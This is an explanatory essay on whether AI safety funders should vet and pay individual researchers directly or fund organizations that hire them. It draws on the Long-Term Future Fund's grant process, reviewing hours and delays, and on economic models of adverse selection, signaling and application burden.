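# Grantmaker vetting capacity and adverse selection when funding individuals instead of organizations

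## Two ways to check the people a grant pays for

Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, spend much of their money on people's time. They can judge individual applicants and pay each a stipend, or they can fund organizations that hire and manage staff. Critics of paying individuals object that small applications take more reviewing time than part-time grantmakers have, and that independent grants attract people whom organizations would not hire.

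Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) blended real applications into a hypothetical one to show donors what more money might fund. The applicant is a junior software engineer who needs about $40,000 to continue research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) for six months. If the engineer applies to the fund directly, a fund manager reads the application and a stipend arrives some weeks later. The engineer could instead get a job at a research nonprofit that already holds a grant. The nonprofit would advertise the position, interview the engineer and offer a salary, and the funder might never learn the engineer's name.

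Vetting means checking, before paying any money, whether an applicant and a plan are worth funding, for example by reading the engineer's earlier work or calling a former colleague. The stipend requires direct vetting, in which the funder judges each person it pays. For the salary, the funder uses delegated vetting, judging the nonprofit and letting it choose and supervise its own staff.

| Stage | Stipend from a fund (direct vetting) | Salary at a nonprofit (delegated vetting) |
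|---|---|---|
| Selection | A fund manager reads the application and scores it | The nonprofit's staff interview and choose; the funder has judged only the nonprofit |
| Supervision | Usually nobody, unless the engineer finds a mentor or a host | A manager who sees the work as it goes along |
| Renewal | The engineer applies again, perhaps to a different fund manager | The manager decides whether to keep the engineer; the funder decides whether to keep funding the nonprofit |
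| Ending early | Mostly up to the engineer, who can stop and return the rest | The nonprofit can end the job and give the post to somebody else |

The routes differ most in supervision. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), called both the fund's managers and its grantees "fairly autonomous". But a fund can rely on outsiders for some supervision. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the fund manager Adam Gleave explained why he supported $60,000 for a year of independent research by Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a doctorate in computer science. Gleave held long independent projects to a fairly high standard because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's research experience reassured him, as did about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine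 Intelligence Research Institute. The mentoring gave Shimi someone to answer to, although it was much less supervision than most employers provide.

In a case of delegated vetting from the same report, the fund gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety lab at Cambridge, for doctoral students and computing equipment. Gleave recognized that the money might support a student the fund would not have chosen. He accepted that risk because he doubted the fund could judge the students any better than Krueger, and because Krueger had a strong incentive to recruit well and needed to make offers quickly. Gleave still did a little direct vetting by looking through a list of the prospective students beforehand.

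A funder that delegates still makes checks, but only once per grant, however many people the grant pays. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, put every grant through legal due diligence and formal approval. For a standard grant to a US charity, approval by its outside partner could take a few weeks and one or two hours of the grantee's time. Especially complicated grants sometimes took three to six months or more.

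Grantmakers have borrowed several terms from economics for what can go wrong when a buyer knows less than a seller. *Adverse selection* occurs when weaker candidates are more likely to enter or remain in a pool and the funder cannot tell them from the others. Gleave hesitated over doctoral funding because governments, universities and supervisors already pay for most of the good students, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people whom other funders have refused. *Moral hazard* arises after the grant, when the funder cannot see what the recipient does. If the engineer takes the $40,000 and spends half of the six months on a start-up idea, the fund may never find out. Better selection does not remove this problem, because even very able people can lose focus.

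An applicant's *outside option* is their best alternative to the grant. Lowe Lundin of EA Funds wrote in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that people who cannot get a grant in time may settle for a doctoral place or a secure job. A strong outside option can lead good applicants to withdraw while they wait for a decision.

The *base rate* is the share of a pool that is worth funding before anyone has screened it. If 20 of 100 applicants have projects worth funding, the base rate is 20%. No fund observes this number directly, and a fund's acceptance rate is a poor substitute for it. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. For the following eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported 19.3%. But Zhang and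 Parikh described applications in the second period as unusually good and donations as unusually low. At least part of the fall therefore came from a shortage of money, which forced the fund to reject people it would have funded earlier.

The change was in the *funding bar*, the lowest expected value relative to cost at which a fund will make a grant. Zhang and Parikh placed the invented engineer's stipend among the projects the fund might add if it had $10 million to spend in six months, which would have meant a lower bar than any in its history. At the bars it actually used, the fund would probably not have paid the engineer. But the two managers cautioned that an applicant's quality and fit with the project, which their sketches mostly left out, weighed heavily in real decisions.

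Grantmakers also use the bar as a unit of value. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) compares two ways to improve on giving $1 million to a project exactly at the bar. Finding a new project worth ten times as much per dollar adds as much value as another $9 million spent at the bar. Spotting that an existing proposal is worth one and a half times the bar adds the equivalent of $500,000. By this arithmetic, misjudging a borderline applicant loses far less value than missing an outstanding one, so the number of wrong decisions is a poor measure of how well a fund has vetted.

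### The Long-Term Future Fund

Much of the evidence on direct vetting in AI safety comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was part of EA Funds, a group of donation funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The fund's focus was the long-term future of civilization, and its later grants went mostly to work on AI risk. Few other funders made grants in AI safety when it started in 2017, as its former head Parikh (2026) recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

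Lundin counted more than 820 grants from the fund, worth just under $35 million in total. The average was a little over $40,000, close to what the hypothetical engineer asked for. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years, split between independent research and helping people change careers.

The total includes more than grants to individuals. Six of the 27 grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report went to organizations or established programmes, and a seventh went to Krueger's lab. The other 20 grants, two of them anonymous, went to individuals or pairs, a few of whom were setting up a course or a summer programme. The fund's overall results are therefore not a clean test of funding individuals.

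Nearly everyone who judged the applications had another main job. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund described its five managers as volunteers. In 2023 Asya Bergal, then the chair, worked at Open Philanthropy, Zhang was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong. This was partly deliberate. Parikh wrote that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, and he doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop equally deep views. Outsiders had asked early on what qualified the managers. Matt Fallshaw, an earlier chair, told one of them that he had followed the field for over ten years and had advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which shows familiarity with the field more than skill at judging research.

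Parikh announced on 11 August 2026 that the fund would close, because he and the other managers had decided to step back from it. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, the same day; the EA Forum's page on the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists both posts under that date. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explicitly treats the successor as a new fund. Parikh did too, because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, the record is weaker evidence about direct vetting in general than 820 grants would otherwise provide, because another team using the same procedure might have chosen quite differently.

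### How an application moved through the fund

Until 2021 the fund ran three funding rounds a year. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) counted the switch to rolling applications, which people could send at any time, as the biggest change she pushed for as chair. In *Get funding for your high-impact project*, EA Funds invited requests for $1,000 to $500,000 and told people the form would take less than an hour. Some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on theirs, according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. A form that short saves applicants time, but evaluators have to find out a lot on their own.

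In the eleven months to March 2024, managers rejected 153 of 825 applications without a full evaluation. The chair assigned each of the others to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and then gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. Zhang and Parikh admitted that the scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers did not work out how good or bad a project was when the decision was clear.

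It is less clear how many people reviewed each application. Bergal wrote in 2023 that by default only one manager evaluated most applications, with herself as a "second eye". According to one answer in the September 2023 question session, a single manager judged the vast majority of grants and the chair then did a sanity check. According to another, two or three people usually rated an application, and more did so when the decision was close or the stakes were high. These accounts are consistent if the chair counts as a rater. Either way, the typical applicant got one careful reader, and Bergal thought the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

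The fund's managers recommended grants, and the charity that housed the fund checked their recommendations before it paid. In 2019 that charity was the Centre for Effective Altruism (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019); by 2023 a related charity, Effective Ventures, did the due diligence and made the payments. These checks offered little protection against funding a weak researcher. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund with some of the same managers, reviewers at this stage look mainly at the finer points of charity law, and almost every approved application passes (*Our grantmaking process*).

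Legal checks could still put individuals at a disadvantage. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025) announced a two-month halt to due diligence and payment. Afterwards, in a notice headed *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds prioritized registered charities in the US and UK and asked everyone else, including individuals, to allow extra time. The engineer with a salary at a nonprofit would have been in the faster group.

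After paying out a grant, the fund did not formally review the person again unless they reapplied. *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* describes one-off decisions as typical and longer commitments as possible. It also mentions turnover among the managers, so a second application could easily go to a manager who had not read the first. Grantees who found a job partway through could return the unspent money, and some did. Rejected applicants could reapply with a stronger case.

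### Reviewing time and applicant quality

A fund's capacity to vet applicants depends on how many apply, how long each takes to assess and how many hours the managers can spare. Spending more hours on applications doesn't change who chooses to apply, which determines whether the applicants are worse than the people organizations see. Either problem can therefore occur without the other. A fund with ten full-time evaluators might face a pool from which employers had already hired the best candidates, and a fund with almost no staff might have excellent applications that nobody has read.

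The objection about time is partly an objection to part-time staffing. The Transformative AI Fund still judges individuals directly, but with a full-time team, so the old fund's shortage of hours is not by itself an argument against direct vetting. Hiring more evaluators would help less with a weak applicant pool. A funder with that problem needs better ways to tell applicants apart, or a grant that attracts different people.

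Limited vetting capacity and adverse selection make each other worse. Adverse selection hurts a funder only to the extent that the funder can't tell strong applicants from weak ones, and a manager with an hour will do that less well than a manager with a day.

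## What economic theory predicts about who applies

The standard account of adverse selection comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about why a car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom. After some months of driving, an owner has a good idea whether the car is sound or a "lemon", meaning a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is less than a sound car is worth, so owners of sound cars tend to keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

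With many grades of car, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car would be worth more in a buyer's hands. Trade still fails:

1. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars whose quality is *p* or less.
2. Because quality runs evenly from zero, the average car on offer has quality *p*/2.
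3. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price.
4. If the price drops, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, average quality drops too, and buyers again find the price too high.

No car sells at any price, because owners know more than buyers about the quality of their cars. If owners knew as little as buyers, cars would sell, since an owner would accept 1 for a car of average quality and a buyer would pay up to 1.5.

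### How a grant differs from a sale

A grant applicant gives up time instead of a car, so the applicant's outside option takes the place of the car owner's valuation. If the people who would do the best research also have the best job offers, a flat stipend works like a single price for all cars, because those people turn it down and people with worse offers accept.

Akerlof's downward spiral of price and quality does not automatically occur in grantmaking, because the funder sets the amount. Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund named a sum, but the fund decided what to pay and whom to refuse. It could keep paying about $40,000 for six months' work whatever its managers thought of the applicants. A disappointed funder is more likely to raise its standards or stop making this kind of grant.

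A stipend also does not rise with the quality of the project. Two people who ask for six months' living costs get similar sums even if one project is worth ten times as much as the other. An employer who spots the better researcher can offer more money to attract them, but a fund that pays by need cannot, however well its managers judge people.

A pool of applicants can be worth funding despite severe adverse selection if research is worth enough more to the funder than the applicants could earn elsewhere. That gap may be much wider than the 50% in Akerlof's example. Suppose each project is worth *m* times the applicant's best alternative income, and project values are spread evenly upwards from zero. A stipend *s* attracts everyone whose alternative pays less than *s*, which means everyone whose project is worth less than *ms*, so the average project in the pool is worth *ms*/2. If *m* is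 1.5, a dollar granted without vetting buys 75 cents of value, so the grants aren't worth making. If *m* is 4, the same dollar buys two dollars of value, even though the people with the best projects still don't apply.

Applicants may also know less about their own ability than car owners know about their cars. Someone who left a software job six months ago can be as unsure as the fund whether they will be good at alignment research. Insofar as applicants are unsure, they cannot select themselves by quality, so other people have to do any sorting.

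### Strong candidates who take jobs

Employers help determine who applies for stipends. If research organizations interview widely and hire the best people they see, the remaining applicants are weaker on average, even if none of them has private knowledge of their own ability. Economists have modelled both this kind of selection and the kind that depends on workers' private knowledge. In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Gibbons and Katz (1991) described a shift in the theoretical literature from what workers privately know about their own ability to what an employer privately knows about its staff.

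This channel is strong only if employers and the funder want the same qualities. A technology company that hires the best software engineers takes candidates away from a fund whose projects need good software engineering, but does much less harm to a fund looking for people who can find mistakes in a philosophical argument about AI.

Employers also face adverse selection. When an organization advertises a post, many of the applicants are leaving another job or have none. Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, argued that current employers know their workers' abilities better than rival employers do, and will presumably try hardest to keep the better ones. If they succeed, the people changing jobs are disproportionately the less able. A research nonprofit recruiting from these applicants has the same kind of problem as a fund reading applications from people whom nonprofits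 turned down. The objection to funding individuals therefore needs evidence that the fund's applicants are worse than the applicants employers choose from, or that employers are better at choosing. Evidence that the fund's applicants are worse than the profession as a whole is not enough.

### Projects that other funders have refused

Each funder's rejections also affect who applies to the others, and in AI safety some funders have paid for projects that another refused. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models a similar problem among banks, where each bank gives loan applicants an imperfect test. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls.

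In an invented example, a fund has 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom have projects worth funding. Its review passes 80% of these good applicants and 20% of the other 700. The fund therefore makes 240 good grants and 140 bad ones, and 63% of its grants go to good applicants.

Now suppose an earlier funder has taken 70% of the good applicants and 15% of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good and 595 bad, so the share of good applicants falls from 30% to 13%. Reviewing with the same skill as before, the managers pass 72 of the good and 119 of the bad, so only 38% of the grants go to good applicants.

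| Who is in the pool | Good applicants | Bad applicants | Grants to good | Grants to bad | Share of grants to good | Cost per good project, at $40,000 a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people nobody has screened | 300 | 700 | 240 | 140 | 63% | $63,000 |
| The people an earlier funder left | 90 | 595 | 72 | 119 | 38% | $106,000 |
| 1,000 people, half from each group | 216 | 784 | 173 | 157 | 52% | $76,000 |

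The mixed pool is the most realistic, because some of a fund's applicants have applied nowhere else. To get back to 63% in the worst pool, reviewers would have to pass only about 7% of the bad applicants while still passing 80% of the good ones, which few part-time reviewers could do.

If bad grants waste money but do no other harm, this degree of adverse selection makes each good project about two-thirds more expensive, as the last column shows. That is less alarming, because a fund whose good projects are worth several times their cost can bear the increase. Funding one of the 72 good projects may also make more difference, because all of them had already failed to get money from the earlier funder, whereas some of the 240 in the unscreened pool might have found another source.

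Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, showed how repeated refusals worsen the pool of applicants. Each refusal multiplies the ratio of good to bad applicants by the same fraction, the chance of refusing a good applicant divided by the chance of refusing a bad one. For the review in the example, that fraction is 20% over 80%, or a quarter, so a pool that starts at 30% good is about 10% good after one refusal and under 3% after two. But Shaffer also found that with more lenders, fewer borrowers went without a loan, and the banks' combined profits could rise if good borrowers were numerous and profitable enough.

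#### When funders make the same mistakes

These figures all assume that the funders' errors are independent. This means that a good applicant whom the earlier funder refused is as likely to pass the next review as any other good applicant, and the same is true of bad applicants.

AI safety funders probably make correlated errors, because they work in a small field and have shared people, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with Open Philanthropy. In the extreme case, both funders would rank applicants in the same order, and the later one would go a little further down the list. The earlier funder would still leave 90 good applicants and 595 bad ones. The later funder would approve 35 of the bad applicants and only 30 of the good ones, down from 72, although the share of its grants going to good applicants would rise from 38% to 46%.

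A bank that mainly fears losses can benefit when its screening errors are correlated with other banks' errors. Shaffer calculated that 20 banks whose independent tests were each 90% accurate would have the same rate of losses as 20 banks sharing one test that was only 53% accurate. But lower losses did not always mean higher profits. In an example with more good borrowers and better repayment by the bad ones, the shared test had to be almost 90% accurate to match the profits from separate tests. Grantmaking is closer to this second case if, as Stein-Perlman's arithmetic implies, missing an outstanding project does far more harm than misjudging a borderline one. A second funder with different blind spots will add some bad grants, but it may also find good projects the first one missed.

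#### Evidence from lenders

Shaffer also looked for the effect in almost half a million quarterly reports from US commercial banks between 1986 and 1995. The effect should be strongest at new banks, because they open to a backlog of people whom existing banks have refused over several years. He found that new banks wrote off unusually few loans in their first year. In years three to six they wrote off loans at about twice the rate of mature banks, and the rate did not come close to normal until the tenth year.

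Inexperience could produce the same pattern. Shaffer thought this unlikely because regulators required new banks to start with experienced staff in key posts. But Akerlof reported that cotton-ginning companies in Iran expected heavy losses in their first years of lending to growers, which he attributed to poor knowledge of the local scene. In Shaffer's second test, banks in cities with more competitors wrote off more of their loans, but he acknowledged that his data could not separate the effect of refused borrowers from other explanations. The link did not appear for consumer loans, where lenders rely on shared credit records. This is consistent with the idea that shared information stops a refused borrower from getting a fresh chance at each bank.

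If the backlog is real, a new grantmaker should expect many of its early applicants to be people older funders have rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund had little reason to worry about this at first, but the problem would have grown as more funders arrived.

A previous refusal may be a good sign about an applicant who keeps applying. In Italy, a bank considering a new borrower can see whether other banks refused that borrower in the previous six months. In *Sharing information on lending decisions*, Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene (2014) found that firms with refusals on record were less likely to keep looking for a loan, but that among firms that did keep looking, those with past refusals were on average more likely to be approved. They proposed a model in which applying is burdensome and weak firms give up after a refusal, so persistence becomes a sign of quality. They noted that other mechanisms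 might also contribute.

The pattern reversed for "opaque" firms, which lenders found hard to assess, and past refusals counted against them. A new researcher with no publications looks more like an opaque firm than a well-documented one, so a fund should probably not give such an applicant much credit for persistence alone.

### Grantees who return for renewals

A fund that begins with an excellent pool of grantees can end up with a poor one if the best grantees leave. An insurance textbook that Akerlof quoted says that adverse selection is possible whenever customers are free "to persist or to discontinue". Grantees have that freedom, and those who impress an employer take a job, so requests for another grant may come from those who didn't.

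Of 100 grantees from the unscreened pool in the example above, 63 are good and 37 are bad. If 42 of the good ones and seven of the bad ones find jobs when their grants end, and everybody else applies for a renewal, the fund has 21 good applicants and 30 bad ones. The share of good people falls from 63% to 41%, even if nobody has hidden anything.

Albertazzi and his co-authors describe a 1991 model by Lockwood in which employers interview applicants but also consider how long they have been unemployed. The employers treat a long spell of unemployment as a sign that other employers have already tested the worker and found them unsuitable. A grantmaker could use the number of past grants in the same way and become more sceptical with each renewal.

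Such a rule would be unfair to people who stay independent because the work suits them. By then, a fund also has better information, because it can read what the applicant produced with the last grant. If someone reads that work, vetting can counter this kind of decline in the applicant pool more easily than any other.

### Reasons the pool might be better

Hidden information can also push selection the other way. *Too much investment* (De Meza and Webb, 1987) models entrepreneurs who all need the same investment but differ in their chances of success, which lenders cannot fully observe. The most promising entrepreneurs gain most from a loan and are the keenest to borrow, so the borrowers who would drop out if loans became slightly more expensive have the worst prospects. In this model too many people borrow, and a higher interest rate helps by driving out the weakest. Stiglitz and Weiss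 had earlier used different assumptions and found the opposite, too little investment.

Economists came to call the favourable case *advantageous selection*, a term de Meza used in the title of a 2001 paper on insurance. The two theories predict different effects when a grantmaker lowers its stipend. In the lemons theory, the best applicants leave first because they have the best offers elsewhere. If de Meza and Webb's reasoning applies, the first to leave are those who care least about the project. A funder could in principle learn which theory fits by varying its stipends and watching who stops applying.

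Low pay is the usual reason to expect favourable selection, but accepting it is evidence of commitment only if the fund knows what the applicant turned down. Somebody who gives up a well-paid engineering job for a modest stipend probably cares about the research, and people who care may also be persistent and have good judgement about what to work on. But a person with no other offer would accept the same stipend just as readily. To tell them apart, the fund could ask applicants about their job offers.

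Some good researchers apply for grants because their line of research is so new that no organization is hiring for it. Others can't get a visa for the country where the jobs are, or can't move because of family. Because of these obstacles, the applicant pool includes some strong candidates, and lacking a research job is less reliable evidence that employers thought someone was weak. The obstacles don't make the people they affect better than average.

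Both kinds of selection can operate in the same fund. An experienced scientist with an unfashionable idea and a recent graduate who has failed ten interviews may both apply for the same amount. In theory, which kind dominates depends mainly on how closely job offers track the quality of the research a person would do, but the strength of that relationship cannot be determined from theory alone.

### Application cost as a screen

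A funder can influence who applies by making the application harder. The classic analysis of this idea, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), showed that employers can learn about ability from an educational qualification, even one that teaches nothing useful, if able people find it easier to acquire.

In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less able *y* and the more able *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers skip the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, which means *y*\* is above 1. More able workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, which means *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the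 employer could not tell them apart.

Spence included time in the cost of signaling, so a long application form is a doubtful signal. A strong applicant who has already thought a project through may write the proposal in half the time a weak applicant needs. But if the strong applicant's hour is worth three times as much, the form costs them one and a half times what it costs the weak applicant. Lengthening the form would then deter strong applicants more than weak ones, and the form is an even weaker signal if applicants have AI write the answers.

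Applicants also differ in their chance of success. Even when a form takes everyone the same effort, people who expect to win have more reason to fill it in. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong this effect can be, using a field experiment on a cash programme for very poor families in Indonesia. The government normally surveyed households thought to be poor and enrolled those that passed a test based on about 30 easily observed facts, such as house size and motorbike ownership. In randomly chosen villages, families instead had to travel to a registration site to take the same test.

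The trial covered 400 villages. Applying took only about half a day's work and a few kilometres of travel, for benefits averaging $130 a year for six years. In a 2013 draft, Alatas and colleagues reported that the families who received money in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than those enrolled under the usual system. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to get the benefit, although only about 60% of them applied.

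Making the application more burdensome did not improve selection further. The researchers randomly varied the distance to the site and whether one or both spouses had to attend. In some cases the extra burden reduced the number of applicants, but it deterred richer and poorer families in roughly equal proportions. In another version of the work, *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* (2013), Alatas and colleagues estimated that it would take a change as drastic as tripling the wait, to nine hours or more, to improve selection detectably. Their explanation was that richer families already expected to fail the test, so any burden at all was enough to keep most of them from applying.

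This result only partly applies to grants. The programme was looking for people whose time had a low market value, while research funders are looking for people whose time often has a high one. A small amount of effort also deters weak applicants only if they expect to be refused. Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 more to a weak applicant than their next-best plan, and they have a 20% chance of passing the fund's review. Applying is worth $2,000 to them on average, so a form that takes an hour will not deter them. A strong applicant with an 80% chance and a job offer almost as good as the grant might gain only $2,000 from winning, so applying is worth $1,600 to them. If the form took $1,800 worth of each person's time, only the weak applicant would apply.

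Waiting is also a burden, and it is heaviest for the same people. Shaffer observed that a loan can lose its value if the decision comes late, as with a seasonal farm loan or a house purchase with a deadline. Likewise, a grant can lose its value to a researcher whose job offer expires in two weeks if the decision takes two months. The Long-Term Future Fund's short form therefore kept only one part of the burden low.

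The accuracy of the review affects who applies as well as who gets a grant. In *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani (2024) modelled applicants who weigh the burden of applying against their chance of winning. Stronger candidates apply more readily because their chances are better. When reviewers' judgements in a field contain more noise, weaker candidates are more likely to win by luck, and in the model applications to that field rise. They tested this on the European Research Council, a large public funder of science, after it changed how it divided its budget among fields. Increasing the noise of a field's evaluations by one standard deviation raised its number of applications by 0.4 standard deviations.

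The council's fields were competing for shares of one budget and a small fund's applicants are not, so the size of that effect may not transfer, but the incentive should. If a fund's managers have too little time to read carefully, their decisions become noisier, more people with weak projects find it worth applying, and the managers then have more applications to read in the same number of hours.

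## How much reviewing time small grants take

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants totaling about $9.1 million. Bergal gave these figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* and wrote that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, though this might be falling. The fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, but in practice they worked less.

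The table assumes five managers in 2020 and eight in the later year, each working five hours a week for 50 weeks. There were five in December 2020. Bergal did not say how many there were in the later year, when guests came and went. Nine people put their names to the question session that Linch opened in 2023, but some had only just joined.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
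| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |
| Managers' hours in the year (assumed) | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Hours per application | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Hours per grant, counting time spent on rejections | 37 | 7.6 |
| Dollars granted per hour | $1,000 | $4,600 |

The average grant hardly changed in size, so giving away seven times as much money meant making nearly eight times as many grants. The estimate of hours for 2020 is probably too high, because the fund then worked in three rounds a year and managers had little to read between them. The later figure is also uncertain, ranging from about 50 minutes per application if five managers worked three hours a week to about five hours if nine managers worked ten hours a week. One manager, answering in Linch's question session, put the fund's whole staff at around 1.5 full-time equivalents, or 3.4 hours per application. These hours also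 had to cover email, meetings and votes.

In 2019, Habryka estimated that if the managers knew an applicant only from the form, and the plan needed real skill, they had to spend at least another five hours, and often ten, on interviews, references and the applicant's case. Without this extra vetting, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. If the managers had dismissed half of the 878 applications at a glance and vetted the rest this way, they would have needed an extra 2,200 to 4,400 hours, more than doubling the total in the table.

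Those hours would have been cheap compared with the grants. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023) lists a salary of $120,000 to $240,000, or roughly $60 to $120 an hour before benefits. At that rate, the extra vetting would have cost between $130,000 and $530,000, or 1.5% to 6% of what the fund gave away that year. The reviewing in the table would have cost $460 to $910 per grant, less than 3% of the average grant. Small grants take more reviewing per dollar than large ones, but the cost is still modest. The fund's difficulty was finding people who had the time and whose judgement it trusted.

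The Long-Term Future Fund also made far more grants per person than Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team. Its 250 grants a year came to more than 160 per full-time equivalent. The manager who gave the staffing estimate guessed that Open Philanthropy's team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or around 50 each. These numbers are rough, and the manager had first guessed 50 to 100 grants for Open Philanthropy's team. A colleague also thought that Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger, which may well justify spending more time on each.

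### Part-time managers and a continuous queue

Bergal thought the fund was badly set up for its workload, and that her own switch to rolling applications had made this worse. Managers with other jobs had been able to keep a few weeks free for each round, but now every application had its own deadline, so they had to find a steady number of hours every week. The workload grew further when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a large fund financed by its founders disappeared. More people applied, less money was available, and each decision became harder.

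Nobody could require the managers to work regular hours, because they had no line manager. Bergal said she was one of the managers whose hours others couldn't rely on. Zhang, posting as Linch, attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's doubts about whether the fund was a better use of her time than her main job at Open Philanthropy. He found those doubts puzzling, because he would have expected her fifth hour at the fund in a week to be worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy.

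Turnover also took up time. Matt Wage and Helen Toner left during Bergal's time at the fund, and Gleave, Hubinger and Becca Kagan all left after serving as permanent managers, generally to concentrate on their other work. Training a part-time manager takes about as long as training a full-time one, but the fund gets only a few hours of work a week in return, and loses those too if the person leaves within a year.

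The chair, Bergal, did much of this work. She assigned applications, gave second opinions and kept track of everyone's deadlines. She estimated that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long the main evaluator had been at the fund. If she spent 20 minutes on each of 878 applications, that alone would have taken almost six hours a week.

Hiring more people did not necessarily help Bergal. She had tried recruiting managers she considered less strong, and found that they created more work at the point where the fund was slowest. They sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought excellent, or missed a reason a project might do harm. Since she could not tell from a short summary how far to trust it, she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

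One commenter suggested letting junior staff approve low-risk grants alone and send the rest to senior colleagues. Parikh answered that quite a few grants look marginal to some people but harmful to more experienced managers. If so, junior staff would often fail to recognize which applications to send to senior colleagues.

#### Delays

The fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Ryan, a critic in the question session, pointed out that the average must have included many easy decisions, and that the fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. Parikh doubted that the fund was slower than comparable funders. Another participant, who had raised money for traditional nonprofits, guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months. No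 one in the exchange had comparable figures for other funders.

The managers may have had enough hours to keep up with new applications despite the long waits. About 2.4 applications arrived each day in the year to March 2023. If each stayed open for 54 days on average, about 130 were open at any time. At 2.3 hours each, reviewing them all would have taken 300 hours, or under two months of one person's full-time work. If the managers were otherwise keeping pace with new applications, they could then have answered everyone quickly without working more hours per week than before.

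The managers may not have been keeping up with rising applications, but irregular hours probably explain part of the delay. The fund already had automatic deadline reminders, and Linch suspected that once managers had ignored one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next. The shortage of money also slowed decisions, because the managers held some applications in the hope of new donations and tried to pass those applications to other funders. The fund eventually told applicants that it might miss their deadlines and that they should also apply elsewhere.

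### What happened when the National Science Foundation dropped deadlines

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had the opposite experience to Bergal's when it dropped the twice-yearly deadlines for four Earth-science programmes in April 2015. According to *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), the programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 but only 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines. The fall is more striking because researchers had been unable to submit proposals for the previous three months, which should have created a backlog.

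Comparing one year with the next can't rule out other causes. In *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, Fesler and Fox (2022) compared the NSF's Antarctic and Arctic programmes, which had dropped their deadlines, with similar programmes that had kept them. To estimate what would have happened in each programme with deadlines, they used an average of the similar programmes, weighted to closely match that programme in the years before the change. Each programme received 120 to 130 fewer proposals than estimated. The share of proposals that reviewers rated only "fair" was also 4 to 9 percentage points lower than estimated, so the missing proposals may have been disproportionately weak. But Fesler and Fox reported no tests of statistical significance. They chose the two programmes from a sample of 12 after checking how well the method fitted, and warned against generalizing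 from them.

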